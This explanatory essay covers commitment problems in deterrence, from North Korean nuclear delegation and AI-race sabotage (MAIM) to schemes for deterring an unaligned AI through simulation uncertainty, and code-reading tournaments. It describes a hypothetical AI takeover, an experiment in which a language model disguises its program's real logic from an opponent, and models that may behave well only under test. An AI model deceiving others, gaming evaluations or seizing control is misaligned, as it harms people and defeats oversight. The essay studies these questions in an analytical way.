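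That analysis grew out of a study of five ways in which Kim could pass on the authority to launch:

| Arrangement | What happens if Kim is in danger or dead | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Commanders carry out an order he prepared in advance | Everything depends on Kim, so enemies have a strong reason to target him; the plan is inflexible |
| Devolution | A named successor takes command | The successor may decide not to retaliate, or may become a rival |
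| Delegation | Kim orders a strike, and officers decide how to carry it out | He may give the order too late, or too early out of fear |
| Pre-delegation | Officers may launch under set conditions if they lose contact with him | Officers who misunderstand the situation may launch by mistake |
| Hybrid | Selected units may launch short-range weapons, but only Kim controls long-range ones | The risks of delegation remain for those units |

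The automatic arrangement suits a ruler who trusts nobody else with the decision. But enemies may doubt that a prepared order would get through during a war, and if they do, the arrangement won't deter them from attacking Kim. He would then face what strategists call "use or lose" pressure, because he might have to launch early in a crisis or lose the chance to launch at all.

In March 2026, North Korea also changed its constitution. Article 89 gives Kim command of the nuclear forces and permits him to delegate the authority to use them to the state nuclear command organisation. The provision for an automatic strike is in the 2022 law, not in this article. Bulin suggests in *North Koreaʼs constitution includes a mechanism for an automatic nuclear strike* that the change was a response to the American seizure of Venezuela's president in January and the killing of Iran's supreme leader in February.

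Analysts disagree about how much has changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) treats the article as the first mention of delegation in North Korea's nuclear command arrangements. It links this to the spread of North Korean weapons across more platforms, since mobile launchers in remote areas are harder to destroy but may lose contact with the leadership. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) says the article very probably only makes existing plans public. Publishing them may still help deter an attack on Kim. Reddy's *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers* (2026) reports that the government posted the full text on its official web portal in November.

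### Leverage that will expire

Weak's device may be safe today but useless in a few years, once Strong has learned how to destroy it. That prospect can cause a fight now, even though both sides would prefer a settlement.

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that because war is destructive, there is normally some agreement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One reason they may fail to reach it is that the rising side can't bind itself to respect the agreement later. The declining side may then attack, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked, because it fears the terms it will have to accept in peacetime.

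Suppose Strong and Weak play the example game ten times, and Weak's device works only in the first round. Weak gets 4 in that round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 13. Suppose instead that Weak can use its first-round advantage to fight and force a permanent settlement. The fight destroys 2 of the 10 units in every round, and afterwards Weak gets 3 per round and Strong gets 5.

| Outcome over ten rounds | Strong | Weak |
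|---|---|---|
| Strong shares every time | 60 | 40 |
| Weak fights in the first round | 50 | 30 |
| Strong shares once, then takes | 87 | 13 |

Both players prefer permanent sharing to the fight. Strong would promise to share for all ten rounds, but from the second round on, it would get 9 by taking and only 6 by sharing. Weak fights because it foresees that Strong would break the promise.

Strong can't solve the problem by offering more at the start. Even if it could hand over all 10 units in the first round, Weak would end up with only 19. With four rounds instead of ten, that payment would be enough, since Weak would get 13 by accepting and 12 by fighting. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Bargaining breaks down when power shifts so far and so fast that the rising side can't offer enough beforehand to make up for what the declining side will lose.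 This can happen even if both sides know everything about each other, so perfect prediction wouldn't prevent it.

Strong's promise can prevent the fight even if Weak isn't certain that Strong will keep it. Suppose Weak thinks Strong will keep its promise in every later round with probability *r*, and otherwise take in every one. Weak then expects 13 + 27*r* from peace, which is at least 30 if *r* is at least 63%.

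### States and advanced AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to a race to build superintelligence. They expect a state that falls behind to fear for its survival, because a rival with superintelligence might dominate everyone else. The lagging state can threaten to sabotage the leader's project, with anything from covert cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the leading AI powers and could keep any of them from trying to seize sole control.

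The lagging state is Weak here, and it will lose its leverage if the leader succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that this may tempt rivals to act while they still can. They note that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. To keep MAIM stable, they recommend clear steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what is happening inside.

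A state that expects to lose its independence may want to sabotage the project whether or not it has threatened to. In Schelling's terms, its threat is then a warning, which doesn't need a commitment device. But if sabotage could start a nuclear war, the state may prefer to back down when the time comes, so the other side may doubt its threat.

This is one of several doubts that Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, raises about MAIM. Taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival, he breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it:

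- China will expect to lose almost all of its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
- China will then delay American AI development by at least six months through sabotage or attacks (60%).
- The United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Together, these give MAIM about a 25% chance of describing what will happen. The percentages are Delaney's personal judgements, but his objections don't depend on them. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas an AI project can grow in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The leader might also move its computers into hardened underground sites or spread the training over many places, which would have the same effect on the threat as lowering *p* in the example game. In reply to his own objections, Delaney argues that an unclear threat can still deter, and that today's data centres are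 few and easy to damage, so protecting them would take years in which the rival might catch up.

He also argues that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race for superintelligence should, oddly, not want the leader to adopt the strongest possible computer security. If rivals can see into the leader's projects and disrupt them by cyberattack, they have less reason to resort to missiles. Strong would in effect leave itself open to Weak's threat of cyberattack so that Weak wouldn't turn to a more destructive one.

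The leader could instead try to convince its rivals that they have nothing to fear. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States might promise not to use powerful AI to threaten the survival of other countries. They start from Powell's problem, which is that a promise made today must still be in the country's interest once it is overwhelmingly powerful, when other countries may no longer be able to punish it for breaking its word. Its leaders may also change, or want more as they become able to get more.

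Spending money to show good intentions doesn't solve this. In the ten-round game, Strong could burn 5 units at the start, but it would still prefer 9 to 6 in every later round. A Strong that plans to take also gains more from preventing an early fight than one that plans to share, so it would be at least as willing to burn the units. Patell and Guest see more promise in costs that depend on what the country does later. For instance, the country could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise. In the ten-round game, Strong would have to forfeit more than 3 for each Take, or more than 27 for taking in all nine later rounds. For a country on the verge of dominating the world, the necessary sum could be enormous, and losing it might matter little if AI had made the country's economy vastly richer.

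The country could also try to make domination impossible, for example by building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Patell and Guest point out that developers can't yet make AI systems refuse reliably. Rivals would have to verify that the systems they know about would refuse and that there are no secret ones. The systems would also have to build the same refusal into any successors they helped develop.

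Patell and Guest conclude that a credible promise is difficult to make if everyone is certain that the United States will gain such power. It becomes easier if rivals doubt that such dominance is possible, that the United States will achieve it, or that the United States would use it against them. A temporary promise may also be enough if rivals expect to catch up. Like Weak in the ten-round game, they need only enough confidence in restraint to prefer waiting to attacking.

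## Threats carried out in simulations the stronger party cannot rule out

A weaker party might also protect its threat by putting it where the stronger party can't reach it. In 2007, Rolf Nelson suggested that humanity (Weak) could do this against a hostile AI (Strong) by making the AI doubt whether its world is real.

### Nelson's promise

Nelson imagines that in 2040 someone accidentally releases an AI whose only goal is to work out a certain calculation to 400 decimal places. The AI is about to turn the whole Earth into a computer to do this, which would kill everyone.

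People can't stop a hostile AI in 2040, but they can make a public promise now. They promise that if they build a friendly AI instead, they will later ask it to simulate the hostile one, with the goals and observations it would have had in 2040. They will let the copy run until it believes it is about to destroy humanity. If the copy goes ahead, they will switch it off before it finishes its calculation. If it relents and rewrites itself to be friendly, they will let it finish the calculation by some harmless method.

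A real hostile AI would have read this promise on the internet. It couldn't be sure whether it was the real AI of 2040 or a copy being tested in 2050, so it would have a reason to spare humanity.

Striking first doesn't remove this threat, which works only because the AI is uncertain whether it is real or a simulated copy. If it is a copy, the people it attacks are also simulated, and the people testing it are outside the simulation, watching for such an attack. If it is real, it has nothing to disable, because the people who made the promise will die without building a friendly AI and nobody will punish it.

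In *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), Nelson notes that the philosopher Adam Elga described a similar case three years earlier. Dr. Evil, safe in a battle station on the Moon, learns that his enemies have made an exact duplicate of him in a replica of the station and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, but says he is "not entirely comfortable" with this. Nelson suspects that Elga wouldn't surrender in Dr. Evil's place.

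One reader of a later discussion said she would refuse too, because a copy of her would gladly suffer so that the original could win. Another pointed out that Nelson's AI can't reason this way, because a calculation done inside a simulation is still a real calculation. Switching off the copy would stop a calculation that both the copy and the original want.

### Binding itself before it looks

Slepnev, who devised the number game, objected that before the AI looks at the outside world, it can change itself so that it no longer responds to such threats. An accurate simulation of the AI will include this change, so the simulators will find that punishing the copy achieves nothing.

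A reply in the same discussion points out that the simulators may intend to punish the AI anyway. If it expects this, binding itself may be a mistake. The reply compares three probabilities, all as the AI estimates them:

- P_b is its chance of finishing the calculation if it uses up the Earth and nobody switches it off.
- P_g is its chance of finishing if it spares the Earth.
- P_n is the chance that it is not in a simulation.

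An AI that ignores the threat succeeds only if it is real, so its overall chance is P_b × P_n. An AI that heeds the threat has a chance of P_g in either case. Ignoring the threat therefore pays only if:

P_b × P_n > P_g

Suppose P_b is 0.9 and P_g is 0.6. If the AI is 80% sure it is real, ignoring the threat gives it a 72% chance, compared with 60% for sparing humanity, so it uses up the Earth. If it is only 50% sure, ignoring the threat gives it a 45% chance, so it does better by sparing humanity. The threat works if the AI thinks there is at least a one-third chance that it is simulated.

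A smaller request can work even if the AI thinks it is less likely to be in a simulation. If sparing the Earth lowered the AI's chance of finishing its calculation only from 0.9 to 0.89, a simulation probability of just over 1% would be enough. The simulators can also improve the reward. If they guarantee that an obedient copy will finish its calculation, the required probability in the original example falls from 33% to 23%.

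The reply doesn't fully answer Slepnev. If the AI binds itself before it looks at the world, it hasn't yet read anyone's promise, so it has to work out P_n by reasoning alone. The reply also assumes that the simulators will punish copies they can't influence. This takes little effort, since they only have to switch off a program, but it gains them nothing. Strong and Weak are then back in the game of commitments, where each wants the other to expect it to be stubborn.

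### Paying instead of punishing

The threat also doesn't work on an AI that wants to make as many real paperclips as possible. Such an AI doesn't care about simulated paperclips, so it loses nothing if someone switches off a simulation. To influence it, the weaker party has to offer something in the real world.

In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi proposes that if humanity builds a friendly AI and spreads across much of the universe, it should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. When a hostile AI takes over in one of these simulations, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe if it prevents anyone from building other dangerous AIs and binds itself to let humans live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. If it refuses, it gets at best a computer to run on.

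An AI that spares humanity loses one planet if it is real and gains ten if it is simulated. If it values each planet equally, it should spare humanity when it thinks it has more than a 1/11 chance, or about 9%, of being simulated.

The AI must bind itself before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation, and trying to find out first counts as a refusal. A real AI may later conquer other star systems and become almost certain that nobody is simulating it, but its earlier commitment will still prevent it from harming the humans on Earth. Early commitment, which protected the AI in Slepnev's objection, protects the humans here.

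The AI also has less reason to commit to refusing such an offer, since it expects to gain from it. Soares thinks this depends on what the AI values. If it cares about how its copies fare on average, creating a huge number of copies and rewarding only the obedient ones may amount to a threat, which a sensible AI would ignore. Matolcsi answers that he would treat even the disobedient copies well enough that they would be glad to exist.

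The AI may also be giving up more than one planet. It might want to use the whole Earth as a factory for its first spacecraft, and building elsewhere could delay it. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that each year of delay puts about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of reach. If aliens are expanding towards us, he thinks the loss could be up to one part in a hundred million. That is far more than ten planets, so he suggests raising the offer to around one ten-millionth of humanity's resources.

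Even then, the offer wouldn't prevent all killing. An AI racing to take over before its rivals might use weapons of mass destruction, because a better chance of controlling the universe is worth more to it than a few planets. Matolcsi would offer the AI fewer planets the more people it killed, but he doesn't expect this to stop such an AI.

### Who would pay, and how much?

Soares argued that the number of simulations makes no difference to an AI that cares about the total number of paperclips. Such an AI compares what it gives up in the histories where it wins with what it receives in the histories where humanity wins, and running a trillion simulations doesn't increase the resources humanity has to offer.

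Let *p* be humanity's chance of winning, *y* the share of the universe it would then pay, and *c* the share that a victorious AI gives up by sparing the Earth. The trade benefits the AI if:

*p* × *y* > (1 − *p*) × *c*

If *y* is one ten-millionth and *c* is one year's delay at Ord's figure, *p* has to be above about 0.2%. Another reader reached a similar conclusion from ordinary bargaining theory. A weaker party with a small chance of winning a fight can expect a settlement roughly proportional to that chance, and simulating its opponent doesn't entitle it to more.

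Soares thinks the relevant *p* could be far smaller than people's usual estimates. His argument uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum physics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of history. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of surviving may just be unsure whether making AI safe is easy or hard. If it is hard, humanity may lose in almost every branch that starts from today, rather than in four out of five. If survival required 75 lucky quantum coin tosses, the survivors' branches would make up only about one part in 4 × 10²² of the total. The survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the losers, even by trading everything they had.

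Matolcsi replied that a civilisation that separated from ours 200 years ago could make the same offer, so the payers needn't come from branches that split off today. He also found Soares's estimate hard to reconcile with working on AI safety. If one researcher's life's work can noticeably improve humanity's chances, a few lucky events over several decades must be able to do so too, because quantum randomness affects which people are born.

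Soares agreed that 75 coin tosses could change a great deal over 50 years, but was less sure they could in the last few years before an AI takes over. He thought this left a dilemma, because the people who care most about saving us are in the branches that split from ours most recently, and almost all of them die with us. More distant branches contain more survivors, but those survivors have many other lost populations to save.

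Another participant suggested a kind of insurance. Suppose three alien species each face an independent 50% chance of losing to their own AI. They agree that any species that wins will spend up to a thousandth of its resources rescuing the others. A species then dies only if all three lose, so its risk falls from 50% to 12.5%.

Soares objected that species that think further may discover they were never in much danger. They would then not want to pool risk with species likely to fail, just as nobody wants to share health insurance with a heavy smoker who already has a large tumour. The reply was that everyone would have wanted to join the insurance at the age of ten, before anyone had started smoking. This is the updateless argument again, and it requires the winners to honour an agreement they would have made before they knew they would win. Failures may also be highly correlated. If nearly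 all species like ours are unable to make AI safe, the pool will have few winners to cover everyone else's losses.

Soares gave up one argument after discussing a possible bet with Matolcsi. He had said that survivors couldn't tell which hostile AIs had really arisen elsewhere, so they would mostly make offers to AIs that never existed. He accepted that this needn't spoil the trade, as long as a real AI can't distinguish its own situation from the simulated ones. Survivors could also look for alien species in their own part of the universe that were about to build a hostile AI.

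But he thinks this makes the simulations unnecessary. If aliens who want to save us live within reach, they can buy us from the AI once they meet it, provided the AI has kept a record of our brains. He expects other aliens to bid too, and he expects any future we got this way to be strange rather than pleasant.

### Would the AI take the idea seriously?

In *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012), Nelson lists ways his scheme could fail. One is that the AI may be unable to believe it is in a simulation. For example, a theoretical design called AIXItl can't act sensibly in a world it knows contains computers as powerful as itself, and the simulators would need such computers. He also observes that humans never change their behaviour because of simulation arguments, and that other intelligent beings may be the same.

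Matolcsi himself is an example. He believes we are probably in a simulation, but tentatively concludes that this shouldn't affect what we do. He thinks the AI's position is different because it has a clearer idea of what its simulators would want. Still, he admits that an AI might not give up a real planet for a reward from simulators it has never seen.

The simulations also have to be good enough to fool an AI that has just taken over a world. Matolcsi suggests that the simulators could, if necessary, use real planets surrounded by fake stars, and that they could also tamper with the AI's reasoning so that it underestimates humanity's chance of success. A real AI that calculated a tiny chance would have to wonder whether someone had tampered with its reasoning too.

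Nelson lists possible obstacles, including the expense of the simulations, the risk that a simulated AI escapes, and the chance that a future society forbids creating minds for such tests. Ethical limits can also help an AI tell whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi would refuse to create a permanently miserable AI, so an AI in that state could conclude that it was real and had no reward to hope for.

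### Would anyone keep the promise?

Weak's device in the example game protects the same Weak that builds it. Here, the people who have to keep the promise are already safe. Nelson expects they may lose interest or, if the promise is vague, fulfil it in some trivial way.

One critic of the trade compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever gets rich, which the adult ignores. Matolcsi answered that he would probably keep the vow if it covered only one hundred-millionth of the adult's money. The critic replied that this fraction could matter much more to future people who think that twice the resources can do twice as much good.

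Matolcsi eventually made a weaker promise. If humanity wins and nobody has found a serious new objection, he will argue for the scheme and spend a significant part of his own resources on it if necessary. Several readers had worried about blackmail, and this promise leaves room to avoid it but is also less binding.

The offer can work even if the AI is uncertain that people will keep their promise. If only half of the surviving civilisations would keep it, the offer is worth half as much to the AI, and people can make up for this by promising twice as much. That doesn't help if victory changes people's values so predictably that almost none of them keep the promise.

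### Simulators with other demands

An AI that suspects it is in a simulation still has to guess who is running the simulation. Another civilisation might reward it for sparing a different species, and another hostile AI might reward it for making staples. Nelson recognises that such possibilities could outweigh the one he proposes, in which case people could not predict or influence what the AI does.

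Matolcsi thinks successful humans, or beings like them, are the most obvious candidates to run such simulations, because they have a particular reason to simulate this moment in history. He also expects them to offer more for the Earth than others would. Many people would give up ten distant planets to save one inhabited by humans, but a paperclip maker has no reason to give up ten planets for one.

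A victorious AI could also run simulations of its own, rewarding young copies of itself that ignore humanity's offer. If it wins 90% of the time, it has to run only a ninth as many simulations as a victorious humanity would to produce the same expected number. For an AI that only wants more paperclips, this changes little, because handing its own planets to a copy creates no extra paperclips. But the strategy could persuade an AI that mainly wants to survive, since the copy would expect a reward for taking over. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to judge this strategy.

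He had hoped to get much more from such an AI. The simulators would guarantee its survival if it handed power to a friendly successor, give it a 50% chance of survival if it only spared the humans, and give it at most a 25% chance if it harmed them unnecessarily. Readers pointed out that anyone else could make the AI similar offers, and he agreed that this part of the plan probably wouldn't work.

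## Tournaments between players who read each other's strategies

The theory of program games assumes that players write their commitments without mistakes and read each other's correctly, but real players may do neither. People have tested the theory by entering readable programs in prisoner's dilemma tournaments, and more recently by having language models write the programs or judge between written strategies.

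### Programs written by people

In 2013, members of the online forum LessWrong entered 21 programs in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma tournament. Each program played each of the others once, received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to cooperate or defect. A program that ran out of time scored as if it had cooperated, while its opponent scored as if it had faced a defector.

The top three programs ignored their opponents' code and chose at random, according to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time and scored 39 points.

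The tournament's results were partly luck. Three entries behaved identically, always cooperating, but scored 24, 26 and 28. When a reader replayed the tournament 100 times, Sy's program came third on average, and the original runners-up came sixth and seventh.

The two programs that did best in the replays were hardly more cooperative. The first, by Quinn, defected against everyone except the three unconditional cooperators. It waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that tried to simulate it could run out of time and get 0 points instead of 1. The second, by selbram, mimicked opponents that passed a certain test. Although selbram had hoped for a lot of mutual cooperation, the program defected in every match of the original tournament.

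Defecting scored well because so few programs punished it. Another reader found that, of the programs that had cooperated with selbram's, all but two would also have cooperated with a program that always defects. A conditional commitment with a mistake like this in its condition gives its maker no leverage. One entrant had noticed the mistake in their own program, and also that it defected against itself, but submitted it anyway.

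A second tournament followed in 2014, with eleven programs and matches of 100 rounds. This time, programs could run each other but not read each other's code. In 963 of 1,000 repetitions, the same three programs tied for first place. All three simulated the opponent to test whether it would punish a defection, then cooperated if it would and defected if it wouldn't. The program that always defected never got past the first stage.

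The three winners tested each threat and gave in if it was real, which is how Weak would want Strong to behave. But a player in a 100-round match can retaliate in the next round and often gains by doing so, whereas Weak has no next round in a single encounter.

### Programs written by language models

A language model could in principle read its opponents' programs, which most of the 2013 entrants failed to do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such programs. They collected 239 strategies that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates.

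The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed the comments and disguised the strategies' names, and 84% of the time when they also scrambled the other names in the code. Models did worse on programs that use random numbers. Newer models would probably do better on all of these tests.

An accuracy of 84% is more than enough for Weak's device to deter Strong in the example game, but nobody wrote these 239 programs to deceive a reader. The test also measures only how a program treats a player that always cooperates, not whether it would punish a defector.

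The researchers then had a model called Kimi K2 play both sides of two games. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, played for ten rounds per match. The second was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the opponent's colour, the opponent loses 2 points.

The players wrote a new program for each of ten matches, and the researchers repeated the series ten times. Before writing each program, a player could see the results so far and the opponent's previous program. During the match, the new program could read the opponent's current code. The researchers told some players only to maximise their score, told others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and allowed a third group to mislead the opponent.

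All three kinds of player generally did best against cooperative players. The other two kinds exploited the cooperative players only moderately, and the deceptive players didn't do much better than their opponents.

One deceptive player in the Coin Game noticed that its opponent's moves were completely predictable. It planned a program that would work out the opponent's reply to each possible move and choose accordingly. To hide this, it planned to copy parts of the opponent's code so that the program would look familiar, and to put the real decision inside a function called "naive_greedy_move". This disguise might fool a weaker party that only skims the code, but running the program would reveal how it actually chooses its moves.

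Programs used the opponent's current code most in the first match. After that, the players adapted mostly between matches, by studying the previous program and the results. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple variants of tit for tat, which don't need access to code. Much of the cooperation in these experiments was therefore due to repetition, as it was in 2014.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also calculated what would happen in a population where the more successful kinds of player become more common. In the Coin Game, the plain score-maximisers took over from every starting mix of players. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive players.

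The same model played both sides, so these results don't show what happens when one side reads or writes programs better than the other. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models rewrite a player's code in response to the opponent's code, but they tested this on coordination games and a cooperative foraging task, where threats matter much less.

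### A recipient who can't resist

Weak's position is worst when it has no way to harm Strong. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) studies such a case. In an ordinary dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the result. In Glass's version, the dictator has 60 units and can either share them equally or take them all. Before deciding, it reads a short text describing how the recipient would behave as dictator.

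Glass assumes that an amount *v* is worth ln(1 + *v*) to a player, where ln is the natural logarithm, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before:

| Dictator's choice | Worth to the dictator | Worth to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Share (30 each) | 3.43 | 3.43 |
| Take (60 and 0) | 4.11 | 0 |

In Glass's tournament, dictators shared in 55 of 81 encounters, even though recipients couldn't reduce the dictators' payoffs. The harm *h* was therefore 0, and because harm limits leverage in program games, the recipients should have had no leverage.

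They did so because the players also swapped roles. Each strategy met every strategy, including a copy of itself, once as dictator and once as recipient. Adding up the two rounds gives:

| | Other shares | Other takes |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares** | 6.87, 6.87 | 3.43, 7.55 |
| **Takes** | 7.55, 3.43 | 4.11, 4.11 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The recipient does have a threat, because it can take when its own turn comes as dictator. Unlike resisting in the example game, carrying out this threat benefits the player that makes it.

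Sharing once lowers a dictator's payoff by 0.68, and receiving a share is worth 3.43, so one share received makes up for about 5.07 shares given. Glass calls this ratio the exchange rate. It depends heavily on the assumption that each extra unit is worth less than the last. If every unit were equally valuable, the exchange rate would be exactly 1, and two players who shared with each other would do no better than two who took.

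### The nine strategies and their judge

The strategies are plain English texts, some only a single sentence long. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the texts of both players and decided what the dictator's strategy required:

| Strategy | Rule for the dictator | Takes from |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share if the recipient would share with Mirror | Selfish |
| Cooperation coalition | Share only with conditional sharers; take from selfish strategies and from those that share with them | All except Mirror, Conditional cooperator and itself |
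| Chivalry | Treat the recipient as it would treat someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish |
| Conditional cooperator | Share with others that reciprocate; treat doubtful cases as reciprocators | Generous, Selfish |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with strategies that seem kind or cooperative | Selfish |
| Universalizability | Share if copies of the recipient would share with each other | Selfish |
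| Intelligence | Share if the recipient's decisions depend on the other player in a non-trivial way | Generous, Selfish |
| Generous | Always share | Nobody |
| Selfish | Always take | Everybody |

The judge can recognise the same rule in different words, so this arrangement avoids the fragility of programs that compare texts. Glass had two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, repeat the 81 decisions. They agreed with the first judge on 79 and 78 of them, and disagreed only on borderline cases.

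The judge's own leanings still affect the outcome. When Mirror meets a copy of itself, each should share if the other would. Mutual sharing satisfies this rule, but so does mutual taking, and the text doesn't specify which to choose. Löb's theorem settles the same question for two FairBots, but here the judge chose sharing, on the grounds that strategies of this kind are cooperative by nature. Glass accepts this as the author's likely intention, but describes it as a feature of the arena, not of the strategy.

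Suppose the judge had decided that two Mirrors take from each other. Universalizability, whose move against Mirror depends on that decision, would then take from Mirror, and Mirror would take from it in return. If nothing else changed, Mirror would fall from first place to fifth. Agreement among the three models doesn't remove this worry, because they may share the same bias.

The judge also reads every text for every player, so no player can read better than another. The transparency experiments by Duclaux and colleagues had the same limitation.

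### Why conditional sharers did best

The scores follow directly from how often each strategy shared and how often others shared with it. The last column shows what each strategy earned in its nine rounds as dictator alone:

| Strategy | Shares given | Shares received | Score | As dictator only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 8 | 8 | 59.06 | 31.6 |
| Cooperation coalition | 3 | 7 | 59.01 | 35.0 |
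| Chivalry | 5 | 7 | 57.65 | 33.6 |
| Conditional cooperator | 7 | 7 | 56.30 | 32.3 |
| Anti-exploiter | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 31.6 |
| Universalizability | 8 | 7 | 55.62 | 31.6 |
| Intelligence | 7 | 6 | 52.86 | 32.3 |
| Generous | 9 | 5 | 48.08 | 30.9 |
| Selfish | 0 | 1 | 40.43 | 37.0 |

Selfish never gave anything away, but only Generous shared with it. Generous came second to last because Selfish and three conditional strategies took from it. Cooperation coalition kept 3.38 more than Mirror by giving five fewer shares, but lost 3.43 by receiving one fewer, so Mirror came first by 0.05.

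Six of the nine strategies are weakly dominated, meaning that some alternative does at least as well against every opponent and better against at least one. The exceptions are the top three, all of which share conditionally. An author who is unsure what the others will submit therefore has a reason to choose one of those three, as long as the others choose from the same nine.

That condition is serious because Glass chose a small pool in which seven of the nine strategies share conditionally. With a second copy of Generous, Cooperation coalition would have beaten Mirror. Glass acknowledges that no strategy is best against all possible opponents, since someone could always write an opponent that recognises it and takes only from it.

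The finding that sharing can be advantageous is less sensitive to the details. Glass varied the value of a share while keeping the 81 decisions fixed, and modelled authors who favour whichever strategies do well. Taking won when a share was worth less than half as much as taking everything. Selfish almost disappeared once a share was worth 55% as much. In the tournament, a share is worth about 84% as much.

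### Protection by third parties

Generous never punishes anyone, so it has to rely on others to defend it. Mirror doesn't defend it. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous, but Mirror still shares with the coalition because its choice depends only on how the coalition would treat Mirror.

Chivalry defends Generous by taking from any strategy that would take from Generous. For example, Conditional cooperator gained 0.68 by taking from Generous but lost 3.43 when Chivalry took from it in return. Exploiting generous players yields a net gain only if they outnumber protectors by more than 5.07 to 1, so one protector can shield five.

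But third parties may disagree about whom to protect. Cooperation coalition punishes Generous for supporting selfish players, while Chivalry punishes the coalition for taking from Generous. The coalition and Chivalry therefore take from each other, although both are meant to encourage sharing.

In Glass's model of how authors choose, this conflict leads to two stable outcomes when authors strongly favour successful strategies. In the first, the population is split equally among Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator, and Generous almost disappears. In the second, Chivalry survives and Generous makes up about 17% of the population. Roughly 80% of 2,000 random starting populations ended in the first outcome. So a weak party usually does better to adopt a conditional rule than to share with everyone and hope for a protector.

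The second outcome also depends on authors caring only about their own scores. It would no longer be stable if about 11% of them wanted to maximise everyone's total payoff instead. Those authors don't need to protect Generous to maximise the total, since the surviving strategies in the first outcome all share with each other.

### If Strong is never the recipient

This protection depends entirely on Strong needing something from a future dictator. If Strong is always the dictator, only the last column of the score table matters, and the ranking changes. Selfish comes first with 37.0, Generous comes last, and Mirror drops into a three-way tie for sixth place. Strong does best by taking every time, and Weak gets nothing.

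However, Strong doesn't have to expect to be the recipient as often as it is the dictator. Sharing now lowers its payoff by 0.68, and a later share would be worth 3.43, so Strong should share if doing so makes it about 20 percentage points more likely to receive that later share. A one-in-four chance of becoming the recipient is enough if the dictator it then meets reliably shares with sharers and takes from everyone else. If that dictator misreads strategies so often that sharing makes it only 70 points more likely to share with Strong, the overall difference is 17.5 points, and Strong should take.

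The later dictator could be a third party instead of Weak. In Glass's motivating example, two civilisations meet for the first time, and one is at least a century ahead and can observe how the other makes decisions. Even if the less advanced civilisation never catches up, the more advanced one may someday meet another that is further ahead.

This protects Weak only if the third party cares how Strong treats the powerless. Strong could adopt the rule "share with anyone who might one day have power over me, and take from everyone else". A Mirror that might have such power would share with it. Even Chivalry, as written, checks only how Strong would treat someone who always shares, and doesn't specify that this person is powerless. None of the nine strategies distinguishes the powerless from those who might gain power. Each was dictator as often as recipient, so the tournament gave their authors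 no reason to consider the difference.

Glass also compares the game to the relationship between people and AI models that don't fully share their goals. People decide how much computing power the models get and whether they continue to exist, and for now the models can do nothing about it. He argues that a model's strategic standing would depend on having a strategy that others can read and "some potential to occupy the dictator role", but not on being conscious. People would then have to find out how a model would behave in that role, even though it might be trying to look good in their tests. In the tournament, by contrast, the judge made sure each strategy did what its text said.
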